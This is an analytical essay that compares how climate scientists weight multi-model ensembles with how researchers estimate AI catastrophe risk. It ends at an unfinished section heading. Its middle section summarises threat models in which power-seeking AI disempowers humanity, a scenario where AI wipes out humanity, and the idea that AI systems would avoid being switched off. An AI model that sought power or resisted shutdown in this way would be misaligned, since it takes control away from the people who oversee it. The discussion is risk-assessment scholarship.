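# Weighting rival models: what climate ensembles teach about conflicting models of AI catastrophe

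## Climate model ensembles and the dispute over how to combine them

A multi-model ensemble is a set of models that researchers run on the same question to compare or combine the results. The best-known examples come from climate science. Dozens of research groups maintain computer models of the Earth's climate, and when they run the same experiment, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide, their results can differ by more than a factor of two. Climate scientists can't wait until 2100 to see which model came closest, so for about two decades they have argued over whether to weight every model equally, trust some models more than others, or treat the spread of results as a measure of their uncertainty.

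Researchers who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have a similar problem. They have many models, some numerical and some verbal, with answers that range from near zero to near certainty. The climate scientists' methods can help them only if the conditions those methods require also hold for AI risk.

### What a climate model computes

The most complex climate models, called Earth system models, divide the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid of boxes and calculate, in small time steps, how air, water and heat move between them. *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research), lists among their physical foundations the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, the Clausius–Clapeyron relation between temperature and water vapour, and the conservation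 of mass and energy. Other components represent land, ice, living things and the carbon cycle.

*Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) used seven models with grid boxes roughly 1 to 2.8 degrees wide, or about 110 to 310 kilometres at the equator, which is far larger than a thundercloud. Modellers therefore replace clouds, turbulence and other small processes with parameterizations, formulas that estimate the combined effect of these processes from the average conditions in each box. The formulas contain numbers that theory and measurement constrain only to within a range. Modellers adjust these numbers within that range until the simulated climate resembles the observed one, which they call tuning. For the latest generation of models, the most important tuning target is the balance between the energy entering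 and leaving at the top of the atmosphere.

Two competent groups can start from the same physics and build different models because they choose different grids, numerical methods, parameterizations and tuning strategies. According to the IPCC, the treatment of aerosols (fine airborne particles) and their effect on clouds is the largest single source of disagreement among Earth system models' estimates of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. Modellers also disagree about whether to tune a model to the past century's warming or to see whether the model reproduces it without such tuning.

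### The same experiments for every model

Comparing climate models is informative only if every group runs the same experiments. The World Climate Research Programme set up the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) in the mid-1990s for this purpose. "Coupled" means that the ocean and atmosphere in the model affect each other. An earlier project, begun in 1990, had compared atmosphere models alone.

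CMIP's first phase included only control runs, simulations in which nothing outside the climate system changes. Later phases added simulations of the past, runs in which carbon dioxide suddenly doubles or quadruples, and a common set of future emissions scenarios. Participating groups put their output in a standard format in a shared archive. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count over 84 models from at least 43 institutes. The IPCC used results from the third phase, CMIP3, in its 2007 report, from CMIP5 in its 2013 report and from CMIP6 in its 2021 report.

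Scientists often compare climate models using two measures of the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual warming, after the climate has settled. Transient climate response (TCR) is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. TCR is smaller because the deep ocean is still absorbing heat at that point, just as the walls of a cold stone house go on absorbing heat for some time after the heating is turned up.

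The IPCC judged in 2021 that ECS is likely between 2.5 and 4.0 °C and very likely between 2.0 and 5.0 °C. The CMIP6 models span a wider range than even the very likely one, so the IPCC's experts were more confident than the models' range alone would have justified.

### Three reasons why a projection is uncertain

A projection of the climate in 2090 is uncertain partly because nobody knows how much greenhouse gas people will emit by then (scenario uncertainty). The climate also fluctuates by itself (internal variability), which can mask or even reverse a warming trend for a decade or so. Finally, different models produce different amounts of warming from the same emissions (model uncertainty).

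Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, worked out how much each source contributes, using 15 CMIP3 models and three emissions scenarios. They fitted a smooth curve to the temperatures from each simulation. The wiggles around the curve gave them internal variability (I). The variance between different models' curves gave them model uncertainty (M), and the variance between the all-model averages for different scenarios gave them scenario uncertainty (S). The total is then the sum:

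T = M + I + S

The sum is a simplification, since M depends somewhat on the scenario, but Lehner and colleagues report that a version with interaction terms leads to similar conclusions. They also checked the curve-fitting step by applying it to repeated runs of a single model, where model uncertainty should by definition be zero. The error was at most 20% of the total for global temperature, which makes the method reasonably safe at that scale, but up to 50% for a small region such as the British Isles.

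For global temperature, internal variability is the largest source of uncertainty in the first years of a projection. Model uncertainty then dominates until about mid-century, when scenario uncertainty becomes the largest source. For global precipitation in CMIP6, model uncertainty is the largest source throughout the century and still makes up more than 60% of the total in the last decade.

The biggest unknown about global temperature in 2100 is what people will do, but climate scientists set it aside when they argue about how to combine models. They assign no probabilities to emissions scenarios, which describe choices that societies have yet to make. They use models to estimate how much warming would follow from a given emissions path. Once the path is fixed, only internal variability and model uncertainty remain. Internal variability stays roughly constant while the warming grows, so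 over many decades it becomes small by comparison. Hawkins and Sutton put it at about a tenth of the expected global warming at a lead time of 40 years. The differences between models get larger with time. For large regions and long periods, then, nearly all the uncertainty that remains under a given scenario comes from the models.

The differences are big enough to matter for policy. In CMIP6, the slowest-warming simulation under the highest emissions scenario shows less warming by 2041–2060 than the fastest-warming simulation under the lowest one. In small regions, chance fluctuations also create differences because they don't average out. In northern South America, two runs of the same model under the same scenario differed by 1 °C for 2081–2100, which the IPCC attributes to internal variability alone.

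Model uncertainty is also the part that better science could in principle reduce, in projections of any length, but progress has been slow. Hawkins and Sutton conceded in 2009 that the uncertainty in equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) had fallen little since the first IPCC report in 1990.

### Different models, or one model with different settings

Model uncertainty has two components. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values of the numbers in a model's formulas. Structural uncertainty concerns which processes and equations the model should contain.

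Researchers can study parameter uncertainty with a perturbed-parameter ensemble, in which they run one model many times and change its settings within plausible limits. This is a controlled experiment, but every run shares the underlying model's structure. Reto Knutti, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich, notes that if the model has no carbon cycle, no choice of settings will reveal how uncertain the carbon cycle is. *The end of model democracy* (Knutti, 2010) contrasts this with a multi-model ensemble, where the structures differ but nobody controls the differences. CMIP models differ in both structure and parameter values, and Lehner and colleagues point out that the two can't be properly separated without perturbed-parameter runs from many of the models, which do not exist.

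Researchers disagree about how much structural error should worry us. No setting of the parameters makes any climate model match all the observations, so every model is structurally wrong somewhere. Some researchers have concluded that the models are too wrong for anyone to attach likelihoods to them at all. Knutti doesn't go that far. He notes that engineers successfully design aircraft with computer models that can't properly simulate turbulence, so a wrong model can be good enough for a purpose. But he also acknowledges that if many models share a structural flaw, they can agree closely on a result and all be wrong.

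### An ensemble of opportunity

Climate scientists call CMIP's collection of models an ensemble of opportunity because it contains whatever models research groups happened to have and were willing to contribute. The models are neither a random sample, like the people a pollster surveys, nor a systematic one, like the evenly spaced temperatures at which someone might test a new alloy.

If 20 of 25 models show a region getting drier, we can't conclude that the region has an 80% chance of getting drier, because nobody has defined the population that the 25 models are a sample of. Knutti also suspects that the sample is biased toward the middle of the range. Most groups submit only their best model, all of them calibrate it carefully to the same observations, and no group deliberately pushes its model to extreme behaviour. For something like ECS, which nobody can measure directly, he suggests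 that groups may also prefer a result close to everyone else's because that is more comfortable than being an outlier. He admits that this is hard to confirm or reject. If he is right, the true uncertainty is wider than the ensemble's spread.

Resources affect the sample too. According to Katzenberger and colleagues, contributors range from long-established centres to newer groups that run adapted versions of models built elsewhere, and one centre may submit several close variants of its own model. In an average with equal weights, a centre that submits three variants has three times the influence of a centre that submits one.

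### From equal votes to assessed ranges

Climate scientists began by averaging models once CMIP made the data easy to get. They were following weather forecasters, who had found that combining several models usually works better than relying on one, partly because the models' errors cancel. The IPCC's 2001 report presented many results as averages over models, along with a measure of how much the models varied. Its 2007 report relied largely on averages of CMIP3 models. According to Katzenberger and colleagues, the 2007 report included projections only from models with predecessors in earlier generations, so not all available models had equal weight.

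In 2002, Filippo Giorgi and Linda Mearns proposed giving less weight to poor models. The slogan "the end of model democracy" came from Vladimir Kattsov at an IPCC meeting in 2006. Model democracy means giving every model in an ensemble the same weight.

Knutti used the phrase as the title of his 2010 editorial, adding a question mark. He opens with a host deciding whether to put up a tent for tomorrow's garden party, based on a newspaper forecast, the opinion of the farmer next door and a look at the sky. The host must decide whether to give all three equal weight, and whether a second newspaper would add anything, given that newspapers all draw on the same few weather models. An important limit of the analogy is that the host has past experience of the farmer and the newspaper, whereas nobody has ever checked a century-long climate forecast against the outcome.

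Knutti thought equal weighting was hard to defend, but he also wrote that weighting was proving "harder than expected". He found that in most cases one can infer little about a model's projections from how well it matches present-day observations. He thought discarding a few clearly defective models would be less controversial than agreeing on the best one. He warned that climate modelers will become overconfident if they measure progress by how far their models converge. He also predicted that uncertainties in climate projections would not shrink much in the near future and might grow as models became more complex. Consistent with this, Lehner and colleagues compared the next two generations of models and found more model uncertainty in CMIP6 than in CMIP5.

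Formal weighting schemes appeared in the 2010s. In 2015, Benjamin Sanderson and colleagues published a way to measure how far a model duplicates others. In 2017, Knutti and several co-authors combined it with a measure of how well each model matches observations, and tried the scheme on Arctic sea ice and temperature. In a commentary that year, *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, Collins welcomed the work as "a step forward but not the final word". He cautioned that Arctic sea ice is a favourable case, because the models have known errors there that directly affect the projection. For rainfall, models share large errors and in places disagree even on whether it will increase or decrease, and nobody had found a comparably simple test.

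In 2021 the IPCC's *Future Global Climate* estimated future global temperature by explicitly combining several kinds of evidence, which the IPCC had not done before. It used the models' projections, observed past warming, and a separate assessment of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) and transient climate response (TCR).

Most published studies still use unweighted averages. Katzenberger and colleagues, writing for researchers about to start on CMIP7, think it may be impossible to give rules that hold for every study.

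Researchers who model AI risk now cite climate ensembles as a precedent. Climate modellers share basic physics, run agreed experiments, report results in the same units and can test their models against temperature records going back to the nineteenth century. Even so, they have no agreed rule for weighting models. Which parts of their practice carry over to AI risk modelling, which may have none of these advantages?

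## The rival models of AI catastrophe and whether they answer the same question

An AI risk model is any explicit account, in numbers or in words, of how AI could cause a catastrophe and how likely that is. A philosopher's chain of premises counts, and so does a calculation of ransomware losses or a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Researchers who want to combine such models first have to know whether the models are about the same event, and most of the models are not.

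### A chain of premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

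| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than safe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
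| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The model's answer is the product of the six probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The third and fifth premises, both at 40%, lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and testing should reveal many problems before deployment. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, still far from the disempowerment of everyone, and people would have a chance to respond.

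In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He holds all these numbers loosely. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regards the product as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true. The model excludes catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI, such as those caused by people misusing AI.

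Splitting an argument into steps can distort the answer. People are reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100%, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. When they judge a later premise, they may also fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting the argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak, as he partly admits, because he was used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his probabilities consistent.

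*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument in claims related to his premises but not identical to them. One claim is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. None of the six premises mentions this. Anyone who compared probabilities for the two versions line by line would therefore be comparing slightly different claims.

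### Estimates built from scenarios

Researchers who study misuse can start from crimes that already happen. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They followed a procedure set out in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and estimated the yearly loss from each kind of attack as a product of four factors:

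expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One scenario concerns gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt it and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 groups worldwide rent ransomware from its makers. They narrowed these down to the groups that have the right size, choose such companies, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through known software flaws. About ten remained. They put the number of attempts at 200 per gang per year, between an estimate of 150 based on staff time and estimates of 350 and 400 based on past successes and on how much income a gang needs. The chance that an attempt succeeds technically came out at 6.4%, because the gang has to complete a series of steps and could fail at any of them. Each success costs the victim about $0.8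 million, mostly in recovery costs. The result is:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues thought the true number of gangs could be anywhere from 1 to 40, and varying that number alone would move the total from about $10 million to about $410 million.

All this is a baseline without AI. The researchers then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts did this for the ransomware scenario, discussed their answers and revised them. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also used simulated experts, made by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional backgrounds. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of losses.

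With AI at the level of October 2025, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, but part of that fall may be an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts.

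*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with an earlier proposal by Jackson and co-authors, which uses a Bayesian network to estimate the chance that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with tables showing how each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Murray and colleagues also write their scenarios as Bayesian networks, but they follow individual attacks step by step, while Jackson's proposal models the wider system, including defences.

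A small example with invented numbers shows how such a network works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI gives attackers a major new capability and a 60% chance that defenders install a good countermeasure. The chance of crossing the threshold is 20% with the capability and no countermeasure, 5% with both, and 1% without the capability. Weighting each case by its probability gives:

0.5 × (0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05) + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.06

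If a test then shows the capability exists, the estimate rises from 6% to 11%. A regulator could decide in advance that any estimate above 10% leads to an audit or a pause in deployment.

The tables get big quickly. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities, and somebody has to supply them. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

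### Forecasts of AI progress

Carlsmith based the 65% for his first premise on forecasts of AI progress and invited readers with different forecasts to use their own. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, specialises in such forecasts. Its scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) within a few years. In one ending the AI systems wipe out humanity, and in the other people keep control.

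One way to make such a forecast is to extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Suppose they can now do tasks that take a person about 10 hours, and that automating research requires the ability to do tasks of about 1,000 hours. That is a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings. If the length doubles every four months, AI systems will reach 1,000 hours in a little over two years. If it doubles every eight months, they will take about four and a half years. Forecasters can then refine the forecast, for example by accounting for AI speeding up its own development.

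This kind of forecast estimates when powerful AI will arrive but not whether it will cause harm, so it should be an input to a risk model and not a separate member of an ensemble of them. In Carlsmith's model, someone who is 95% confident in the first premise and changes nothing else gets a total risk of 7.5%. They should probably change another estimate too, because Carlsmith's hope that AI can be made safe rested partly on having 50 years left for research, and that reason is much weaker if powerful systems arrive in five.

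### Asking people for the final number

Survey researchers ask for the probability directly, without breaking it into steps. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed the 1,321 answers. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

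Each respondent presumably had some model in mind, but it can't be inferred from the survey number. One person who answered 5% might have feared terrorists armed with AI-designed viruses. Another might have feared a loss of control in the year 2200, since the question had no time limit.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, set dates for its forecasts, the last of them 2100. Its participants included specialists in the risks and superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions, and they tried to persuade each other. According to Kauk, the two groups' estimates differ by roughly a factor of ten.

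### Models in words

Some of the most influential accounts contain no calculation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Because developers train AI systems and don't design their goals directly, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have goals that nobody chose and no reason to keep people alive while it pursues them. They are nearly certain of this outcome if somebody builds superintelligence, but they don't claim to know when that will happen.

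Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work even when a new technology is ready. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept for thinking about the future. They consider probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy, and would prefer governments to make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

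Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis, which is the usual one, is that the catastrophe is a sudden large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, gradually weaken political and economic systems until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh treats this as an account of causes and leaves the probabilities to separate work.

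The following table compares the models.

| Model | Outcome | Estimate | By when | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity | About 5% in 2021, over 10% in 2022 | 2070 | None; the estimate includes his guess at how people will respond |
| Murray and colleagues, ransomware baseline | Money lost to one kind of attack | About $102 million | Each year | No significant use of AI |
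| Bayesian network of Jackson and co-authors | A cyber threat crosses a set threshold | A probability, which depends on the inputs | Depends on the threshold | The capabilities and defences entered |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence, with a good or a bad ending | A scenario | Within a few years of 2025 | AI companies automate their own research |
| Survey by Grace and colleagues | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | No date | None stated |
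| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters and specialists about tenfold apart | 2100 | None stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | Close to certain | No date | Someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual change with manageable harms | No number | Over decades | AI spreads at the pace of earlier technologies |
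| Kasirzadeh, accumulative hypothesis | Irreversible collapse of a weakened society | No number | No date | Harms build up faster than society recovers |

### The same number can mean different things

Carlsmith's original estimate and the median answer in the survey were both about 5%, but they were estimates of different things. Carlsmith was estimating the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The survey question covered any catastrophe of similar severity that AI might cause, by any route and at any time. Because that includes Carlsmith's scenario, anyone with consistent views should give the survey question a probability at least as high, and probably higher. A respondent who answered 5% therefore probably thought Carlsmith's scenario was less likely than Carlsmith did.

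The severity of the outcome varies even more. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses "catastrophic risk" for harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. California's law on advanced AI, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. One person could consistently assign a probability of 80% to an AI-related disaster of the size in the California law, 15% to one with several million deaths, and 1% to human extinction. If three people each gave one of these answers, they would seem to disagree strongly but might not disagree at all.

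When models cover different routes to the same outcome, averaging can push the answer in the wrong direction. Suppose the chance of a decisive catastrophe is 5% and the chance of an accumulative one is 10%. The average is 7.5%. But the chance of at least one of them is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

This comes to 15% if they can't both happen, and it is at least 10% either way. Here the models' answers should be added, with a correction for any overlap.

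Conditions cause a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about a world in which somebody builds superintelligence, while Carlsmith's 5% includes a 35% chance that nobody can build the relevant systems by 2070. To compare them, we can divide his total by the probability of his first premise:

0.051 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08

So if it becomes possible to build APS systems by 2070, his numbers imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with nearly 100% for Yudkowsky and Soares. Even this comparison is rough, because an APS system may be much less capable than a superintelligence, and a society that could build either might decide not to.

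Converting between dates is even harder. A 10% chance between 2022 and 2070 would imply about 16% by 2100 if the risk were the same every year, but it surely isn't. In Carlsmith's model, the risk is almost zero until someone can build APS systems, and it might then be very high for a decade. His six probabilities aren't enough to work out the figure for 2100.

We can't convert the losses that Murray and colleagues estimate into a probability of catastrophe. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean $100 million every year, or a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $1 trillion. We would need the whole distribution of losses, especially its upper end, but their scenarios are about common crimes. A $1 trillion loss caused by human criminals also wouldn't count toward Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires AI systems to have sought power themselves.

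Perhaps the most important difference from climate science is that climate projections take an emissions path as given, whereas people who estimate AI risk usually give one number that already includes their guess at what governments and companies will do. Carlsmith's reasoning about the fourth premise, for instance, covers how well people will respond to early accidents and how poor the prospects for international cooperation are. Two researchers might agree on everything about the technology and still give estimates of 2% and 30% because one expects an effective treaty and the other doesn't.

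### What a common experiment would have to fix

AI risk researchers could try something like CMIP's shared experiments, but they would first have to agree on which outcomes to forecast. They could use two, such as at least ten million deaths within five years and the permanent loss of human control over the future, each counted however it came about. Participants would report how much of their probability came from each route, so that nobody would average the probabilities of separate routes when they should be added. They would also give probabilities for several dates, such as 2035, 2050 and 2100, which would remove the need to convert between time horizons.

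The organisers would then specify a few policy scenarios without assigning them probabilities, as climate scientists do with emissions. In one, present rules continue. In another, developers need government approval before releasing any advanced system. In a third, the major powers impose and enforce a halt on training more capable systems.

Participants would need shared inputs too, above all a common path of AI capabilities. In one experiment they might all assume that APS systems become affordable in 2030, and in another that this happens in 2050. The paths don't have to be realistic. Climate modelers run an experiment in which carbon dioxide rises by exactly 1% a year until it has doubled, which nobody expects to happen, because it shows how much each model warms in response to the same increase. An AI experiment would compare estimates of the probability of catastrophe given the same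 capabilities and the same policy. If two researchers' estimates still differed by a factor of ten, different views about how fast AI will advance or what governments will do could not explain the gap.

Finally, participants would publish their workings, because critics cannot check the assumptions behind a bare answer of 5%. Murray and colleagues did this for their ransomware baseline, so a critic can see that the number of gangs depends on an assumed total of 700 groups, and can try a different total.

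In a small experiment of this kind, Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers gave. The identical wording makes the two sets of answers easier to compare, but Kauk warns that the models' answers probably echo published polls. The question also specified neither a date nor a policy, so two respondents could still be answering about different futures.

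A fuller experiment could use Carlsmith's model with little change. The organisers would supply the first premise, and Carlsmith would reconsider the other five for each policy. Murray and colleagues could contribute estimates for cyberattacks if they extended their scenarios to much larger disasters. Survey respondents could answer the new questions directly, but they would also have to divide their answers into steps to show where they disagree.

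Yudkowsky and Soares could also take part. Their answer would be close to 100% on any path where someone builds superintelligence with present methods, and presumably far lower where a halt holds. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis would need more work, because someone would have to decide how to measure a society's resilience and how much each kind of harm reduces it. Kasirzadeh should have the right to reject these choices.

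Narayanan and Kapoor are the hardest case, because they might refuse an experiment in which vastly superhuman systems arrive in 2030, on the grounds that it assumes what they dispute. The organisers could ask them to start from specific abilities, such as writing any software a person can specify, and describe how quickly companies would adopt them and what harms would follow. If they still declined to give a probability, the organisers should record that as a refusal. An ensemble that leaves out everyone who distrusts such probabilities will tend to overrepresent people who have thought hard about catastrophe and worry about it. Carlsmith notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for concern about it.

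Some AI risk modellers would object to standardising the question. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, think the field needs different models for different decisions. A regulator who wants to know whether a system has crossed a danger threshold needs a different model from one who is choosing between safety measures. This is a good reason to keep specialised models, but researchers could still run two or three common experiments and spend the rest of their time on other work.

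### No agreed theory

A more serious objection is that AI risk models lack the kind of known physics that climate models share. Climate modellers disagree about clouds, but they all accept the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, according to which air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. AI risk researchers have no comparable quantitative law.

The closest thing these models have to a shared theory is a pair of claims that, according to Kasirzadeh, often underlie the usual arguments about superintelligence. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI system could combine any level of intelligence with any final goal, so greater intelligence won't automatically bring better values. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would often pursue the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Researchers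 dispute both. Even if both are true, they suggest how things could go wrong but not how likely that is. Much of the risk also doesn't depend on them, since criminals could misuse AI, or society could gradually break down, even if both were false.

Researchers also lack a common language for describing AI risks. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on whether to represent them as event trees, Bayesian networks or something else. For cyberattacks, researchers can at least use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take, but no equivalent exists for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation or loss of control.

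If the models have so little in common, an average of them may not represent anything. Two climate models that treat clouds differently still approximate the same atmosphere. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect something that could outthink humanity, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a technology that people will absorb slowly and keep under control. A figure halfway between them would describe a future that none of the four expects.

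The best reply is that forecasters can answer the same question without sharing a theory. The host in Knutti's garden-party example can compare a newspaper forecast with a farmer's opinion because both concern tomorrow's rain, even if the farmer has never heard of the equations behind the forecast. Jackson and colleagues also point out that epidemiologists combine predictions from multiple models. Researchers who share less theory could also learn more from finding the step where their answers diverge.

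I think the reply succeeds for comparing models and fails for combining them.

The host can go by the farmer's record, and climate scientists can rely on tested physics, which gives them some reason to trust their models in conditions nobody has observed. AI risk researchers have neither a record of past AI catastrophes nor a tested theory. Even if a common experiment gave them a full set of comparable probabilities, they would need some other reason to believe that any weighting of them, equal or unequal, would bring them closer to the truth.

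## Equal weighting and the case for it

The simplest argument for giving every model in an ensemble the same weight is that, unless all the estimates are identical, the squared error of their mean is smaller than their average squared error. This holds without a track record or a tested theory, so it applies to estimates of AI catastrophe as well as to climate models, though it guarantees less than it first appears to.

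### Why an average does well

Suppose four climate models project warming of 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 and 4.6 °C, and the true warming turns out to be 2.8 °C. The mean projection is 3.0 °C.

| Projected warming | Squared error (truth 2.8 °C) | Squared distance from the mean (3.0 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 °C | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 2.4 °C | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3.0 °C | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 4.6 °C | 3.24 | 2.56 |
| Average | 1.02 | 0.98 |

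The mean is wrong by 0.2 °C, so its squared error is 0.04, while the models' average squared error is 1.02. The gap between the two is exactly the variance of the models, which is their average squared distance from their own mean:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the models − variance of the models

0.04 = 1.02 − 0.98

To see why this always holds, we can split each model's error into its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth. The hottest model, for instance, is 1.6 °C above the mean, which is 0.2 °C above the truth. Squaring the sum gives each part squared plus twice their product. The products cancel when we average over all the models, because the models' distances from their mean add up to zero. Only the variance and the squared error of the mean remain.

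Rougier shows in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error* that the mean does at least as well as the average model under any convex penalty, where each extra degree of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the last. Under other penalties, the mean can do worse. For example, if the truth is 2 °C and only an answer within half a degree is useful, averaging two models that project 2 °C and 4 °C gives a useless answer of 3 °C, even though the first model is exactly right.

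The mean can beat the models' average error without beating most of the models. If the true warming were 2.2 °C, the mean would be wrong by 0.8 °C. Two of the four models would be closer to the truth, a third would be equally far away, and only the hottest would be further off. The identity would still hold because the hottest model's large error raises the average.

The mean has this advantage even if the models all lie on the same side of the truth. If the true warming were 1.0 °C, all four models would be too hot and the mean would be wrong by 2 °C, but its squared error would still be 0.98 lower than the models' average squared error. The identity also holds for unequal weights, as long as we use the same weights throughout, so it is a reason to average models but not to weight them equally.

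### When the average beats every model

Climate scientists have seen averages do much better than the identity guarantees. In the IPCC's 2013 report, the ensemble mean matched observations better than all or almost all individual models for many climate variables. Rougier's explanation is that these comparisons cover many places at once. Each model has an overall bias plus errors that vary from place to place, and averaging the models removes much of the local error even if all the biases point the same way.

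For example, suppose ten models are each 0.5 °C too warm overall and have independent local errors with a typical size of 1 °C. Each model's mean squared error across the map is about 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. Averaging the ten models leaves the bias at 0.5 °C but cuts the squared local error to a tenth, so the average has a mean squared error of about 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, well below that of any single model.

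Rougier also ran simulations with 42 models and only 22 regions. When the models' biases were smaller than their local errors, the average had at least a 94% chance of beating all 42. With larger biases, some models beat the average, but the average still did far better than the middle-ranking model.

Real models share some of their local errors too. The IPCC (2007) expected the ensemble mean to outperform individual models only to the extent that their errors were independent. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, tested how far averaging reduces errors in present-day temperature. Most of the improvement came from the first five models, and almost none came after ten. They estimated that about half of the typical error would remain even with an infinite number of models of the same quality. Averaging a few of the best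 models also worked better than averaging all of them, although they had picked those models using the same temperature data.

Averaging can also hide changes. If one model projects a severe drought in the north of a country and another projects it in the south, their average is a mild drought everywhere, which neither model projects. Knutti and his co-authors warn that, for this reason, averaged rainfall projections probably understate the true changes.

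Averaging also helps when each model's range of outcomes is too narrow. Weigel's *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* describes simulations in which combining overconfident models widened the overall range until it covered what could actually happen. Combining models whose ranges were already realistic brought little benefit. Even a poor model can improve the combination if its only fault is overconfidence, but not if it lacks the process that makes prediction possible, such as El Niño in a seasonal model.

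### Four assumptions

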